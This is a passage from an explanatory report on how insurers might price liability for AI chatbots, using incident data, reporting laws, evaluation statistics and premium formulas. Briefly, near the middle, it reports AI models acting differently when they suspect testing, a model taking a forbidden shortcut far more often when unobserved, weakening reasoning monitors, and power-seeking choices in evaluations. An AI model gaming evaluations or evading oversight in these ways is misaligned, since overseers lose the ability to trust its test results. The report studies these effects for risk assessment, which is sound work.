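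Companies also have a legal reason not to write incidents down. In a lawsuit, the other side can often demand internal documents, and an honest account of what a chatbot did wrong could help the plaintiff. McGregor (2026), in *Notes for the Growing AI Safety Ecosystem*, blames this legal risk for companies' failure to share incident data in the eight years since he began work on the AI Incident Database. Many companies do collect complaints and bug reports, which serve some of the same purposes but avoid the word "harm".

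Trout and colleagues point to evidence that insurers don't always make companies more open, and have sometimes helped policyholders hide damaging information to protect them from lawsuits. An underwriter who asks for a log of near misses is also asking the applicant to create evidence that someone could later use against it, in a claim the insurer would have to pay. The applicant's lawyers will probably object, but the insurer should still want the log, because a company that doesn't record its failures is unlikely to fix them.

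Some incidents appear in the records more than once. When Trout and colleagues checked the lawsuit database, they found four disputes that each appeared twice. One was Mark Walters's defamation case against OpenAI, which had separate entries for its state and federal filings. Several users can also send OpenAI notices about the same piece of content, and the published totals don't separate the duplicates. Undercounting may be more serious for an insurer. If a faulty update makes a chatbot mislead 10,000 customers, a news-based database may well record one incident, but the insurer could receive hundreds of claims.

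Even sorting incidents by type involves guesswork. The MIT AI Risk Repository uses language models to classify entries from the AI Incident Database. Its *AI Incident Tracker June 2026 Update* (2026) describes a pilot study that compared the models' classifications with those of human reviewers on ten incidents. A classifier that was wrong a quarter of the time would have about a 6% chance of getting all ten right, so a sample that small can't rule out frequent errors. The repository treats the pilot as groundwork for a larger study.

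### What the law makes companies report

Mandatory reporting could fix some of these problems, because companies would have to report incidents even if no journalist had noticed them. California and the European Union have passed reporting laws, but these mostly cover other kinds of harm.

| Law | Who reports | What they report | When | Who sees it |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| California SB 243 | Operators of companion chatbots | Number of crisis referrals, and protocols on suicidal thoughts | Yearly from July 1, 2027 | The public |
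| California SB 53 | Developers of the largest models | "Critical safety incidents" | Within 15 days, or 24 hours if there is an imminent risk of death or serious injury | State officials; anonymized yearly summary from 2027 |
| EU AI Act, Article 73 | Providers of high-risk systems | Serious incidents | Within 15 days, with shorter limits for deaths and some other cases | Mainly regulators |

California's SB 243, *Companion chatbots* (2025), is the only one of the three aimed at harmful conversations. Each operator must report how many times it referred a user to a crisis service in the previous calendar year, and the state's Office of Suicide Prevention must publish the data. The first reports should cover 2026.

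A count of referrals is hard to interpret. Two apps might each have 1,000 conversations with suicidal users. One recognizes the risk in 900 of them and makes 900 referrals, while the other recognizes it in 200 and makes 200. The second app is much more dangerous but has the lower count. The law also doesn't require operators to report how many users or conversations they had, so the published data won't include a denominator.

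An earlier version of the bill would have been far more useful. According to a California Legislature analysis, it required operators to report how often they detected suicidal thoughts in users and how often the chatbot itself brought up suicide. The second number would have come close to a direct count of one dangerous kind of behavior. The earlier version also required regular outside audits. The enacted law requires neither the counts nor the audits, though it does require operators to use evidence-based methods for measuring suicidal thoughts.

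SB 53, the California Legislature's *Artificial intelligence models* (2025), applies to developers of models trained with more than 10^26 computing operations. It defines a critical safety incident as stolen or altered model weights that lead to death or injury, harm from a catastrophic risk, loss of control of a model that causes death or injury, or a model deceiving its developer in certain ways. A catastrophic risk must involve more than 50 deaths or serious injuries, or over $1 billion in property damage, from a single incident of a listed kind, such as help with a biological weapon. If a chatbot encouraged one teenager's suicide, that would almost certainly not count as a critical safety incident.

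Underwriters can't read the incident reports, because the public can't obtain them through records requests. Even the versions shared with lawmakers and the governor may omit trade secrets (CalMatters, 2025). California must start publishing yearly summaries by January 1, 2027, but these will be anonymized (Fisher Phillips, *California Lawmakers Pass Landmark AI Transparency Law for Frontier Models*).

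Europe's reporting duty covers more kinds of harm but fewer systems. Under Article 73 of the AI Act, the provider of a high-risk system must report a serious incident to national authorities once it finds a causal link, or a reasonable likelihood of one, and no later than 15 days after learning of the incident. The limit is 10 days for a death and two days for a widespread infringement or a serious disruption of critical infrastructure. A company that sells a system under its own name can be a provider even if it had someone else build it, so some deployers have this duty. But the high-risk list concerns uses such as hiring, credit scoring and marking exams, so most shop bots and companion apps fall outside it.

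The reporting duty in Article 73 has applied since August 2, 2026, and Digital Policy Alert, which tracks technology laws, lists it as in force. However, the European Parliament and Council's *Digital Omnibus on AI* (2026) amended the Act to postpone the rules that determine which systems are high-risk. These rules now apply from December 2, 2027 for the listed uses, and from August 2, 2028 for AI in products such as medical devices. It is hard to see who would have to report before the rules apply. Systems already on the market by those dates are mostly exempt until their designs change significantly.

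The amendment also sends some reports to the EU's AI Office instead of national authorities, mainly where one company makes both the model and the system. A separate article requires developers of the most powerful general-purpose models to report serious incidents, which could include some caused by chatbots. Trout and colleagues expect much of the European data to remain with regulators.

Of the three laws, only SB 243 will give underwriters regular public data about harmful conversations, and the data will be of little use without the total number of conversations. An insurer could go beyond the law and require a companion app's operator to report how many conversations the app has each month, how many its detector flagged for suicidal thoughts, and in how many the chatbot raised the subject first. If the app had 2 million conversations in a year and the chatbot raised suicide first in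 40, the rate would be 20 per million. The insurer could compare that rate with the next year's or with another app's.

That figure would still depend on the detector, so the insurer should also pay someone to read a random sample of unflagged conversations. Suppose the reviewer reads 3,000 and finds no missed crises. The insurer could then be 95% confident that the detector misses a crisis in fewer than about one in 1,000 unflagged conversations. Across 2 million conversations a year, that could still mean almost 2,000 missed crises.

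## Turning test results into a claim frequency

A test report gives the underwriter the share of test conversations in which a chatbot behaved badly. The premium depends on how many claims will arrive in a year, which is a much smaller number. The simplest way to get from one to the other is to multiply four numbers:

claims a year = conversations × rate of bad replies × share that cause a loss × share of losses that lead to a claim

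A test measures only the rate of bad replies. The number of conversations comes from the deployer's logs, and the last two numbers are mostly guesses.

### The shop's four claims

The shop's bot in the earlier example had 2 million conversations a year and produced four claims. The table uses invented numbers to show how an underwriter might have reached the figure of four claims. An evaluator ran 3,000 conversations representative of those the bot has with the shop's customers, and in six of them the bot made a false statement about a price, a delivery or a return.

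| Link | Value | Result per year | Where it comes from |
|---|---|---|---|
| Conversations | 2 million | 2 million conversations | Logs |
| Rate of bad replies | 0.2% | 4,000 false statements | Test (6 in 3,000) |
| Share that cause a loss | 2% | 80 losses | Guess |
| Share of losses that lead to a claim | 5% | 4 claims | Guess |

Some customers will notice the mistake, others will never act on it, and the shop will sometimes honor the bot's offer. The underwriter can improve on the 2% by checking what each customer did after a few hundred false statements in the shop's logs. Reading the six failures also helps. If five of them gave a delivery date that was one day off, 2% is probably too high.

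The 5% claim rate is harder to check. In the New York hospital study, about 1.5% of patients injured by negligence filed a claim. If the shop's harmed customers filed at the same rate, the forecast would fall from 4 claims to 1.2.

The test result is uncertain too, because six failures is a small number. Another 3,000 conversations might have produced three failures or eleven. The standard calculation for rare, independent events gives a 95% confidence interval of about 2.2 to 13.1 failures per 3,000 conversations, which corresponds to 1.5 to 8.7 claims a year. A test ten times as large that found 60 failures would narrow the range to between 3.1 and 5.1 claims a year.

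But that range is right only if the two guesses are exact. If each could be wrong by a factor of three in either direction, and these errors are independent of each other and of the test's sampling error, the range becomes roughly 0.7 to 24 claims. A test of unlimited size would only narrow this to about 0.8 to 19. Past a few thousand conversations, the underwriter would learn more by finding out what happens to customers after a bad reply than by paying for more tests.

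Using the wrong unit can cause a larger error than any of these. If the evaluator asked 3,000 single questions, 0.2% is the rate per question. A real conversation with four questions would then have about a 0.8% chance of containing a false statement, and the forecast would quadruple to 16 claims.

### Harms too rare to appear in a test

Suppose the evaluator also looked for replies that encourage self-harm and found none in 3,000 conversations. The true rate could still be above zero. If each conversation has a chance *p* of containing such a reply, the chance that *n* conversations contain none is (1 − *p*)ⁿ. Setting this equal to 5% and solving for *p* gives about 3/*n*, the upper limit on the true rate at 95% confidence.

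If 3,000 tests produce no dangerous replies, the upper bound on the rate is 0.1%, or 2,000 dangerous replies a year across 2 million conversations. To rule out more than one a year, the evaluator would need about 6 million clean tests, three times the number of conversations the bot has with customers in a year.

Running that many tests may be affordable. The road-safety chatbot's evaluator sent 160,000 queries for less than £1,000 in model fees, so 6 million similar queries would cost less than £37,500. Grading the replies is the bigger problem. A grader that wrongly flagged one good reply in 10,000 would produce about 600 false alarms for people to read, and it might still miss the one harmful reply. The test conversations would also have to be varied, because an insurer would learn little from six million small variations on a hundred scripts about how the chatbot treats a customer whose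 problem isn't in any of them.

Testing only the conversations where harm is likely takes far less work. Suppose a companion app has 2 million conversations a year, and one in 1,000 of them, or 2,000, involves a user in crisis. If the evaluator runs 3,000 tests that resemble those conversations and none produces a dangerous reply, the upper bound is 0.1% of 2,000, or two dangerous replies a year. This bound is a thousand times lower than the previous one and requires no more tests. If one in twenty dangerous replies led to a claim, the bound would be 0.1 claims a year, the figure in the earlier example.

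This estimate depends on how many users are in crisis, which is uncertain. It also leaves out harm to users who weren't in crisis at the start, such as someone who begins with a cheerful conversation about physics and develops a delusion over several weeks.

### Extrapolating from the worst queries

A clean test contains more information than the 3/*n* bound uses. A chatbot's reply to the same message varies between attempts, so a message that got a safe reply once might get a dangerous one on the thousandth attempt. *Forecasting Rare Language Model Behaviors* (Jones, Tong and colleagues, 2025) calls the chance of a dangerous reply the message's elicitation probability. Most of the danger in a large deployment comes from the few messages with the highest elicitation probabilities, and the researchers forecast how high those probabilities will get as the number of messages grows.

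Their method has four steps:

1. Take a random sample of messages, say 1,000, and estimate the elicitation probability of each. An evaluator can do this by collecting many replies to the same message, or by reading off the probability that the model assigns to a particular harmful reply.
2. Keep the ten messages with the highest probabilities.
3. Convert each probability *p* into a score, −log(−log *p*), and plot the scores against the logarithm of how rare such messages are. Extreme value theory, the branch of statistics that engineers use to estimate hundred-year floods, gives reasons to expect roughly a straight line.
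4. Extend the line to rarer messages, which only a larger deployment would receive.

In an invented example, the worst of 100 messages has a one-in-a-million chance of getting a harmful reply (10⁻⁶), and the worst of 1,000 has a one-in-10,000 chance (10⁻⁴). The exponent has shrunk by a third, from 6 to 4. A straight line means it shrinks by another third with every tenfold increase in messages. The worst of 10,000 messages would then have about a one-in-460 chance, and the worst of 100,000 about one in 60. The evaluator could make these forecasts without ever having seen a harmful reply.

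The main experiments used requests for instructions on making 19 dangerous chemical and biological substances. When the researchers used 900 requests to forecast the worst of 90,000, 86% of the forecasts were within a factor of ten of the true value. Across all their settings, which included tests of 100 requests, the average error was 1.7 orders of magnitude, a factor of about 50, compared with 2.4 orders of magnitude for a simpler statistical model. The simpler model also underestimated the danger 72% of the time, compared with 34% for the researchers' method.

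A smaller experiment is closer to what an insurer could do, because the researchers collected repeated replies and checked them for useful instructions. The average error was only a factor of about 1.5.

Jones and colleagues also varied the system prompt instead of the user's message. They generated 100,000 prompts for assistants in fields such as sales and medicine, and forecast how likely the worst of them were to make a model choose options such as seeking power. Their forecasts were off by an average of 5 percentage points. An insurer that covers thousands of deployers, each with its own system prompt, faces a similar problem. However, the models answered multiple-choice questions, and those answers may be a poor guide to how they talk to customers.

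The forecasts assume that the test messages come from the same population as the real ones. That assumption fails if users start asking for new things or learn tricks from one another. Fitting a line to ten points also makes the result sensitive to which messages were sampled. The researchers checked their forecasts only up to a thousandfold increase in messages, although they expect the method to work beyond that. Going from 1,000 tests to the shop's 2 million conversations would be a two-thousandfold increase.

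Such a forecast would be useless for the shop's false statements if it were off by a factor of ten, because an ordinary test can measure them more accurately. But a forecast with the same error could be a real improvement for a companion app, where the alternative may be knowing only that the number of dangerous replies is between zero and 2,000 a year.

### Replaying real conversations

Later work at OpenAI addresses the assumption that test messages resemble real ones. In *Predicting LLM Safety Before Release by Simulating Deployment*, Williams, Sheahan and colleagues (2026) take conversations that users had with an earlier model, remove that model's last reply and have a new model write a replacement. They use the share of bad replacements directly as their forecast of how often the new model will behave badly after release.

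The researchers compared such forecasts with what happened after four releases of GPT-5 models, and for one release they registered the forecasts in advance. The median forecast was off by a factor of 1.5, though some were off by a factor of about ten. The method was most useful for behaviors whose rates changed substantially between models. Across all behaviors, its advantage over assuming that the old model's rate would continue was less clear.

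A deployer could do the same with its own logs, after removing personal details. Whenever its model changed, the shop could replay 3,000 recent conversations and count the false statements, at little cost. This is probably the best available way to estimate how often a bot that already has customers gives bad replies.

A new deployer has no logs to replay. Sheahan and Carroll (2026), in *Can public chat data predict real-world AI misalignments?*, tried using a public collection of chats that volunteers had with older ChatGPT models in 2023 and 2024 instead. They replayed about 100,000 of these chats with newer OpenAI models to estimate the rates of 19 kinds of bad behavior, including replies about self-harm and emotional reliance, then compared the estimates with the rates in ChatGPT's real traffic. The estimates were off by a factor of about three on average. For the shop, an error of that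 size would turn four claims into 1.3 or 12.

The errors were about 37 times larger for the six categories that the researchers considered most relevant to agents doing long tasks. These included fabricated facts, the category closest to the shop bot's false statements. So the public chats may be a better guide to a companion app's problems than to a shop's, even though a shop's conversations seem simpler.

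### Why a red-team success rate is not a frequency

Suppose testers try 500 times to trick the shop's bot into promising an unauthorized discount and succeed 30 times, a success rate of 6%. Using 6% instead of 0.2% in the chain would give 120,000 false promises a year, which is far too high because hardly any customers are trying to trick the bot.

To use the 6%, the underwriter would need to know how often real conversations contain attacks of the same kind and skill. If one in 20,000 did, the shop would face 100 attacks a year and about six would succeed. But the one in 20,000 is another guess, and the rate could rise quickly if someone posted a working trick online. A customer who tricked the bot would also struggle to show that they reasonably relied on its answer, so a smaller share of these promises would lead to successful claims.

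For behaviors whose rate changed by at least half between models, OpenAI's forecasts from replayed ordinary conversations predicted the direction of the change 92% of the time, according to Williams and colleagues. Forecasts from deliberately challenging prompts did so only 54% of the time. This suggests that such prompts are a poor guide even to whether a new model is better or worse in ordinary use.

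Red-teaming can also miss the failures that customers will encounter. Jones and colleagues note that testers searching for bad behavior may find examples too rare to occur in practice, or may look for the wrong kind of attack and find nothing.

### When the test differs from real use

The forecast of four claims assumes that customers will get false statements as often as the evaluator did. If the evaluator's questions were tidier than those of real customers, the 0.2% is probably too low.

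Long conversations are especially hard to reproduce. About two thirds of the public chats that Sheahan and Carroll replayed had no more than two user messages. Replaying a longer chat tests only the next reply, so it can't show where a new model would have led the conversation from the beginning. For a companion app, the evaluator will need people or other models to play the user through whole conversations, and a model playing a lonely teenager may give up sooner or later than a real teenager would.

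Grading errors can make the estimate too high or too low. False alarms are fairly easy to remove in a test of 3,000 conversations, because a person can read every reply the grader flagged. Missed failures are harder to find. If the grader caught only 60% of the shop bot's false statements, the six confirmed failures would imply about ten actual failures, and the forecast would rise from 4 claims to 6.7.

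A deployer can make the result look better without making the bot much safer. Suppose the shop corrects the six false answers and repeats the same 3,000 conversations with no failures. The 3/*n* bound doesn't apply to this result, because the conversations are no longer a random sample of what customers ask. The shop could also run several tests and submit the best one. If the bot averages six failures per test, a single test has about a 15% chance of producing three or fewer, while the best of five has about a 56% chance. An underwriter should ask how many tests the applicant ran and insist on new conversations for each.

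A chatbot that answers a question correctly once may get it wrong the next time. *Humanity's First Exam* (Kelly, Kementsietsidis et al., 2026) tested 18 models on 544 questions that people find easy. The five best models were right 96% to 98% of the time on a single try, but averaged 85.8% when they had to be right consistently across repeated tries and closely related versions of a question.

This inconsistency doesn't bias the shop's 0.2%, since a random sample of replies includes occasional errors about as often as they really occur. It matters when someone treats a question as safe after one good answer. If the bot gives the wrong return deadline one time in five, a single check has an 80% chance of missing the problem. If 500 customers ask, about 100 will get the wrong date. The exam's failure rates can't go into the chain because the researchers built the exam from questions that at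 least one model had already got wrong, and 73% of the wrong answers concerned images.

Models may also behave differently when they suspect they are being tested. The UK government's AI Security Institute (AISI) considers this a key problem for behavioral evaluations and has built a tool that simulates more realistic deployments. Evaluators can look for signs of suspicion in a model's written reasoning, but AISI's *How AI systems are becoming harder to monitor* (2026) warns that several properties that make such monitoring possible are weakening.

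It isn't clear whether a model's suspicion that it is being tested raises or lowers the rate of bad behavior in a test. In one exercise, Anthropic's Claude Fable 5.2 took a forbidden shortcut in 34% of attempts, but in only 7% when it was told that the task was part of a benchmark of agent behavior. The previous version's rate fell only from 57% to 53%. peralice (2026), in *Fable 5.2 is a Step Change in Situational Awareness*, calls these results very tentative.

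Hsu and Arnesen (2026), in *Eval-production behavior gaps in agent safety and the role of eval-awareness*, found a gap in the opposite direction. All six models they studied did worse in safety tests than in comparable real situations. Telling a model that it was being tested made no significant difference, but describing what the test measured shifted its results substantially, in one direction if the description was correct and in the other if it was incorrect.

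Both studies concern agents carrying out tasks, so they offer only indirect evidence about conversation. Still, a companion app's model might recognize a scripted message from a suicidal teenager as a test and give a textbook reply that it wouldn't give a real user after months of conversation. An underwriter can't correct for this by adjusting test results by a fixed percentage, because tests may understate the risk for some models and overstate it for others. Replaying real conversations works better because it removes most of the clues that a test is under way.

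Outsiders are starting to work inside a developer to examine such problems. Transluce's *Announcing an Embedded Assessment Pilot with OpenAI* describes a six-week review, agreed in November 2026, of how well OpenAI's own tests capture behaviors such as deception and manipulation.

### Updating the estimate when claims arrive

After a year, the insurer can compare its actual claims with its forecast. One claim when it expected four is encouraging but could easily be luck. To combine the forecast with the actual claims, actuaries start with a prior, a probability distribution that represents their uncertainty about the true claim rate.

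The gamma distribution is a convenient prior because updating it takes only addition. It has two parameters, a shape and a rate, and its mean is the shape divided by the rate. A prior with shape 4 and rate 1 has a mean of 4 claims a year, and carries as much weight as one earlier year with four claims. After each year, the insurer adds that year's number of claims to the shape and 1 to the rate. One claim in the first year gives a shape of 5 and a rate of 2, so the mean falls from 4 to 2.5.

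The result depends on how confident the insurer was at the start. The table compares the insurer's prior with a much wider one that has the same mean (shape 1, rate 0.25).

| Claims in the first year | New mean, prior with shape 4 and rate 1 | New mean, prior with shape 1 and rate 0.25 |
|---|---|---|
| 0 | 2.0 | 0.8 |
| 1 | 2.5 | 1.6 |
| 4 | 4.0 | 4.0 |
| 8 | 6.0 | 7.2 |

The narrower prior puts 95% of its probability between about 1.1 and 8.8 claims. That is close to the range from sampling error alone, so an insurer that uses this prior treats its guesses about losses and claims as nearly exact. The wider prior better reflects the insurer's uncertainty about the shop, and it gives actual claims more weight.

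Experience helps much less with a companion app. With a prior of shape 1 and rate 10, the expected number of claims is 0.1 a year, and a year without claims lowers it only to 0.09. The insurer would need about ten claim-free years to halve its estimate, and by then the app would be using a different model.

A model update makes past claims a less reliable guide, even for the shop, because they came from the old model. The insurer can allow for this by shrinking both parameters. After the first year's single claim, the insurer has a shape of 5 and a rate of 2. If the shop then changes its model, the insurer might halve these to 2.5 and 1. The mean stays at 2.5, but new claims move it further. Six claims in the second year would raise the estimate to 4.25, instead of 3.7 without the adjustment. The insurer has to judge how much to shrink the parameters, and replaying old conversations with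 the new model would help.

Trout and colleagues recommend using evaluation scores as "quasi-actuarial data" in pricing, since claims data will always lag behind the technology. That seems right for the rate of bad replies, which can change with every update. It is less convincing for how often a false statement costs a customer money and how often that customer complains or sues, because these depend more on the customers, the shop and the law than on the model.

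### The missing study

No published study appears to compare chatbots' test scores with the insurance claims that followed. The closest evidence comes from OpenAI's replays, which connect test results to bad replies in real use but not to losses or lawsuits. Outside researchers have little data for such a comparison because there is no public record of how claims on AI policies have developed.

*When Agent Automation Becomes Profitable* (Xu, Dai and colleagues, 2026), a paper on insuring AI agents, points out that a pass or fail score leaves out how much was at stake and whether anyone could claim for the loss. It proposes pricing each task from the agent's recorded actions and the customer's exposure. On a simulated portfolio, this cut the average pricing error from $17,700 to $569 per task. But the researchers' own rules determined the simulated losses, so the result doesn't show that the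 method would predict real losses.

An insurer with enough similar customers could start to fill the gap with its own claims data. Suppose it covers 50 shops like the one in the example, and the chain predicts 200 claims in a year, or one for every 1,000 false statements. If only 100 claims arrive, the insurer can revise the rate to one for every 2,000. If the shops' claims are independent, the sampling error on 100 claims is about 20% either way. The revised rate would therefore be a far better basis for pricing than the two original guesses.

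The insurer could also keep using the revised figure after a model update. If a shop's new model made false statements in 0.4% of test conversations, twice the old rate, the insurer would expect 8,000 false statements a year and therefore four claims. It would still have to check that the new model made the same kinds of mistakes, because a bot that invented refunds would produce more claims than one that misquoted delivery times equally often.

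## Estimating the size of losses and setting a premium

Four claims a year could cost a shop's insurer $4,000 or $400,000, depending on their severity, which is the cost of each claim including legal defense. The insurer has to estimate severity to turn the forecast number of claims into a premium, but it has no past chatbot claims to average.

### What one claim costs

People made most of these mistakes before chatbots did. Trout and colleagues suggest using the costs of similar incidents that didn't involve AI, such as an employee's bad financial advice or defamatory statement. The planning firm's client owed $30,000 in extra tax because of a chatbot's wrong answer, and she would have owed the same if a human planner had given it. An insurer that already covers financial planners has many such errors in its claims files, along with the settlements and lawyers' bills.

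The comparison with a human counterpart works best when the loss is an amount on a bill. It isn't clear whether a court would compare a companion app to a therapist, who owes a suicidal patient professional duties, or to a friend, who doesn't. Chatbots also leave transcripts, and a damaging one can raise a settlement, whereas a dispute over bad advice given by phone may depend on two people's conflicting accounts.

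Public cases are a poor basis for estimating the average loss. Moffatt's award was C$812.02, Wolf River's estimate of its own damages reached $210 million, and the terms of the Garcia settlement are secret. The public record also mostly concerns companies other than deployers. *Deepfakes and copyright suits are writing AI's first loss history* (Sellers, 2026) describes a study of 713 incidents and 249 lawsuits in which deployers rarely appear.

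A deployer pays its lawyers even when it wins, so the average cost of a lawsuit is the defense bill plus the payment multiplied by the chance of having to make it. For the companion app in the earlier example, a defense bill of $1 million and a 40% chance of paying $10 million would give the $5 million average, although each claim would cost either $1 million or $11 million. If the policy had a $1 million limit that included defense costs, the defense bill would use up all of it before the family received anything.

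The shop's claims are smaller, but they also vary. These figures are invented:

| How the claim ends | Share of claims | Cost | Contribution to the average |
|---|---|---|---|
| Refund after a complaint | 75% | $800 | $600 |
| Settlement after a lawyer's letter | 20% | $12,000 | $2,400 |
| Lawsuit that the shop defends | 5% | $60,000 | $3,000 |
| Average | | | $6,000 |

This average is twice the $3,000 in the first example. Almost all of the difference comes from the defended lawsuits, since the average without them is about $3,200. With four claims a year, the shop would face such a lawsuit about once in five years. An insurer that estimated severity from the first year's claims would therefore probably set it too low by about half.

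Severity also depends on what the insurer promises to pay for. From January 2027 the insurer Cowbell will sell a policy that may cover the cost of correcting inaccurate output and notifying the people who received it, according to Insurance Journal's *Cowbell to Offer Standalone AI Liability Insurance for US SMEs* (2026). The shop's bot makes an estimated 4,000 false statements a year. Correcting all of them at $5 each would cost $20,000, nearly as much as all four claims.

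### Why red-teaming doesn't find a ceiling

An insurer worries most about claims far larger than any in the table. Trout and colleagues recommend red-teaming for these, which they compare to crash-testing a car and say "bounds the upper end of the severity distribution". They say elsewhere that such a test measures failure under a given level of adversarial pressure. The bound may therefore not hold under greater pressure.

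Suppose the shop sells baby equipment, and the worst reply the testers get in two weeks is wrong advice about whether a car seat suits a newborn. The underwriter should price this failure because the testers have shown it can happen, but a more skilled tester, a longer conversation or next month's model might produce something worse. Even 500 independent attempts without a success are compatible with a success rate of up to 0.6%, by the 3/*n* rule, and they provide no evidence about tricks that nobody tried.

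The size of a loss also depends on events outside the conversation. The bot gives the same answer about the car seat whether the family never has an accident or a crash paralyzes the child. The damages depend on the injury, the cost of care and the court, none of which testers can see from the answer.

Insurers can't infer a maximum loss from past claims either, because liability losses tend to include rare claims far larger than the rest. Suppose the chance that a claim exceeds some large amount is inversely proportional to that amount raised to the power 1.5. With ten times as many claims, the largest would typically be about 4.6 times as big. An insurer whose largest claim among 200 was $300,000 should then expect the largest among 2,000 to be roughly $1.4 million.

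An insurer can cap its losses with a policy limit. Armilla offers up to $25 million per insured but only $5 million per model, so a company with one chatbot could apparently get only $5 million. CSIS's *The Insurance Industry’s Retreat from AI Threatens to Slow Innovation and Adoption* contrasts specialist limits of $25 million to $50 million with litigation exposures in the billions. The deployer bears any loss above the limit, so it needs an estimate of the worst case as much as the insurer does.

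### The shop's premium

An insurer can still use a red-team finding as the start of a scenario. Suppose 5,000 of the shop's 2 million conversations a year are about car seats, and an ordinary evaluation shows that the chatbot gives wrong advice in 1% of them. That is 50 wrong answers a year. If one wrong answer in 25,000 contributes to a serious injury and a lawsuit, the chance of such a claim is 50 ÷ 25,000, or 1 in 500 a year. At $2 million a claim, this scenario adds $4,000 to the expected yearly loss.

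The table adds this to the four ordinary claims, whose number came from the test results and guesses in the previous section. The right-hand column differs only in assuming that one wrong answer in 2,500 leads to the injury, instead of one in 25,000.

| | Severe claim: 1 in 500 a year | Severe claim: 1 in 50 a year |
|---|---|---|
| Ordinary claims (4 × $6,000) | $24,000 | $24,000 |
| Severe claim ($2 million) | $4,000 | $40,000 |
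| Loading for uncertainty | $7,000 | $7,000 |
| Total | $35,000 | $71,000 |
| Premium (total ÷ 0.65) | $53,800 | $109,200 |

Dividing by 0.65 leaves 35% of the premium for expenses and profit. That share is larger than in the first example, partly because it has to cover testing the bot. The $7,000 for uncertainty is a quarter of the expected loss in the left-hand column and would pay for barely one more ordinary claim. If the insurer also added a quarter of the expected loss in the right-hand column, the charge would be $16,000 and the premium about $123,100.

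The premium roughly doubles even though the test results are the same. No test of the bot can show how often bad advice about a car seat leads to serious injury, because that depends on how families drive and whether they check the manual.

The estimate of four ordinary claims is uncertain too, and eight claims would raise the premium to about $90,800. But an insurer covering 50 similar shops would expect 200 ordinary claims in the first year, so it would soon notice if there were 400. After that, uncertainty about the severe-claim rate would affect the premium most, and that rate is the hardest number to test. To rule out a rate of 1 in 50 with 95% confidence, the insurer would need about 150 shop-years without a severe claim. With 50 shops, that would take three years, and the shops' models would have changed several times by then. Confirming a rate as low as 1 in 500 would take 30 years.

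The insurer can also charge too little and still appear to be doing well. If it charges each shop $53,800 and the true rate of severe claims is 1 in 50 per year, its expected claims are $64,000 per shop, more than the whole premium. Yet in about 36% of years, none of the 50 shops would have a severe claim.

A retention makes the premium even more sensitive to the assumed probability of a severe claim, because it removes the claims that the insurer understands best. If the shop paid the first $25,000 of every claim, the insurer would pay nothing toward refunds and small settlements, and its expected cost for ordinary claims would drop from $24,000 to $7,000. With the same loading for uncertainty, the premium would be about $27,600 if the severe claim were a 1-in-500 event and $82,300 if it were a 1-in-50 event.

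Severe claims account for nearly all of the premium for a companion app, so a tenfold error in the estimated chance of a death claim would mean a nearly tenfold error in the expected loss. The insurer also has no steady flow of small refunds to check its estimates against. It could easily want to charge more for uncertainty than for the loss it expects. The chief executive of Testudo told S&P Global that many insurers don't realize they could be exposed to lawsuits over suicide.

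Insurers can also charge for uncertainty that a better test would remove. Insurance Business' *Insurers cannot price what they cannot evaluate, Gallagher Re warns* quotes an executive at the reinsurance broker Gallagher Re who expects them to do so if independent evaluators can't get access to models. For the shop, access would help with the 1% of wrong answers about car seats but not with the one in 25,000.

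### The formula of Trout and colleagues

Trout and colleagues offer a general pricing formula, which they call schematic:

premium = (severity × probability × exposure × system × sector × accumulation) ÷ (1 − profit margin)

The first three terms give the expected loss. "System" adjusts the price for the chatbot's design and safeguards. "Sector" adjusts it for the industry, since the same error tends to cost more in finance than in stock-keeping. "Accumulation" adds a charge for failures that affect many policyholders at once, a problem that needs separate treatment.

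Some of these factors overlap, so an underwriter can count the same effect twice. Suppose the shop adds a filter that halves its bot's false statements. An evaluator who tests the bot with the filter on will find a rate of 0.2% instead of 0.4%, which already halves the expected loss. If the underwriter then gives a 25% discount for having a filter, the shop pays 37.5% of the original price for half of the original risk. Sector can also be counted twice, because an underwriter who takes severity from claims against financial planners has already allowed for the cost of mistakes in finance.

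Trout and colleagues intend the system factor partly for features whose effect is hard to measure. This suggests that insurers could give discounts only for features the test couldn't capture, such as having staff on duty who can switch the bot off.

A bigger obstacle is that they publish no values for the three multipliers. They do cite discounts from other kinds of insurance, up to about 40% for nuclear plants with good engineering reports and up to 25% for companies with excellent cybersecurity. According to Fortune, AIUC's Rune Kvist has compared passing his company's audit to having airbags in a car, but the comparison doesn't give the size of the discount.

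Without agreed values for the multipliers, two careful underwriters can reach very different prices. Both might start with the shop's $24,000 for ordinary claims and a 10% profit margin. One uses multipliers of 0.75 for the system, 1 for the sector and 1.1 for accumulation, and quotes $22,000. The other uses 1, 1.5 and 1.5, and quotes $60,000. Nothing published so far would show which price is right.

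The formula also has no term for the insurer's expenses. If the shop's 35% covered 30% for expenses and 5% for profit, dividing $35,000 by one minus the profit margin alone would give about $36,800, which is $17,000 too little. An insurer can easily add the missing term. Finding good values for the multipliers will take longer, because insurers have to derive them from claims. Trout and colleagues hope for something like the scores that property insurers use to adjust premiums for the quality of a town's fire service, which developed from a 1915 grading schedule.

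### Pricing from logs

Xu and colleagues price each task from its trace, the recorded sequence of an AI agent's actions, rather than using broad multipliers. Their unit is the "customer-task-trace episode", which combines one customer, one task and one trace. They argue that no single price can suit every user of a model, because deleting a file costs nothing in a test folder but could cost a great deal in a bank's live database.

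Their method works roughly as follows:

1. Sort each action into a class, such as reading, writing, sending a message, moving money or deleting.
2. Score the action on its potential reach, the agent's uncertainty, its timing and how clearly a log could tie a loss to it. Multiply the result by a score for irreversibility, so that an action that only reads data scores zero.
3. Combine the scores for the whole task, giving extra weight to the worst actions, and convert the result into a probability of failure.
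4. Multiply that probability by what a failure would cost this customer, after allowing for the deductible, the limit and doubts about the cause.
5. Add a loading based on the average loss in the worst 5% of outcomes.

In the researchers' worked example, an agent repairs some software and then changes a live database without a trial run. They estimate a 22.1% chance of failure with $29,200 at stake, for an expected loss of $6,453. The premium comes to about $12,300, nearly half of which is the loading for the worst outcomes. Hardly any customer would pay this when, by the researchers' figures, an engineer could review such a task for about $80.

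In a simulated portfolio of 25,000 episodes, with four types of customer and four types of task, the average pricing error fell from $17,700 to $569. The $17,700 was the error from charging a single flat price for the product.

The flat price was easy to beat. The simulation's settings imply an average expected loss of about $75,000 for a financial task and less than $300 for a document task, so a single price for both would be far off. The simulator also generated each agent's actions from the true probability of failure plus a little noise, so the traces nearly revealed that probability. Real traces are less informative. On 5,000 logs from coding agents, the same kind of score ranked a failed task as riskier than a successful one about 64% of the time, compared with 50% for guessing.

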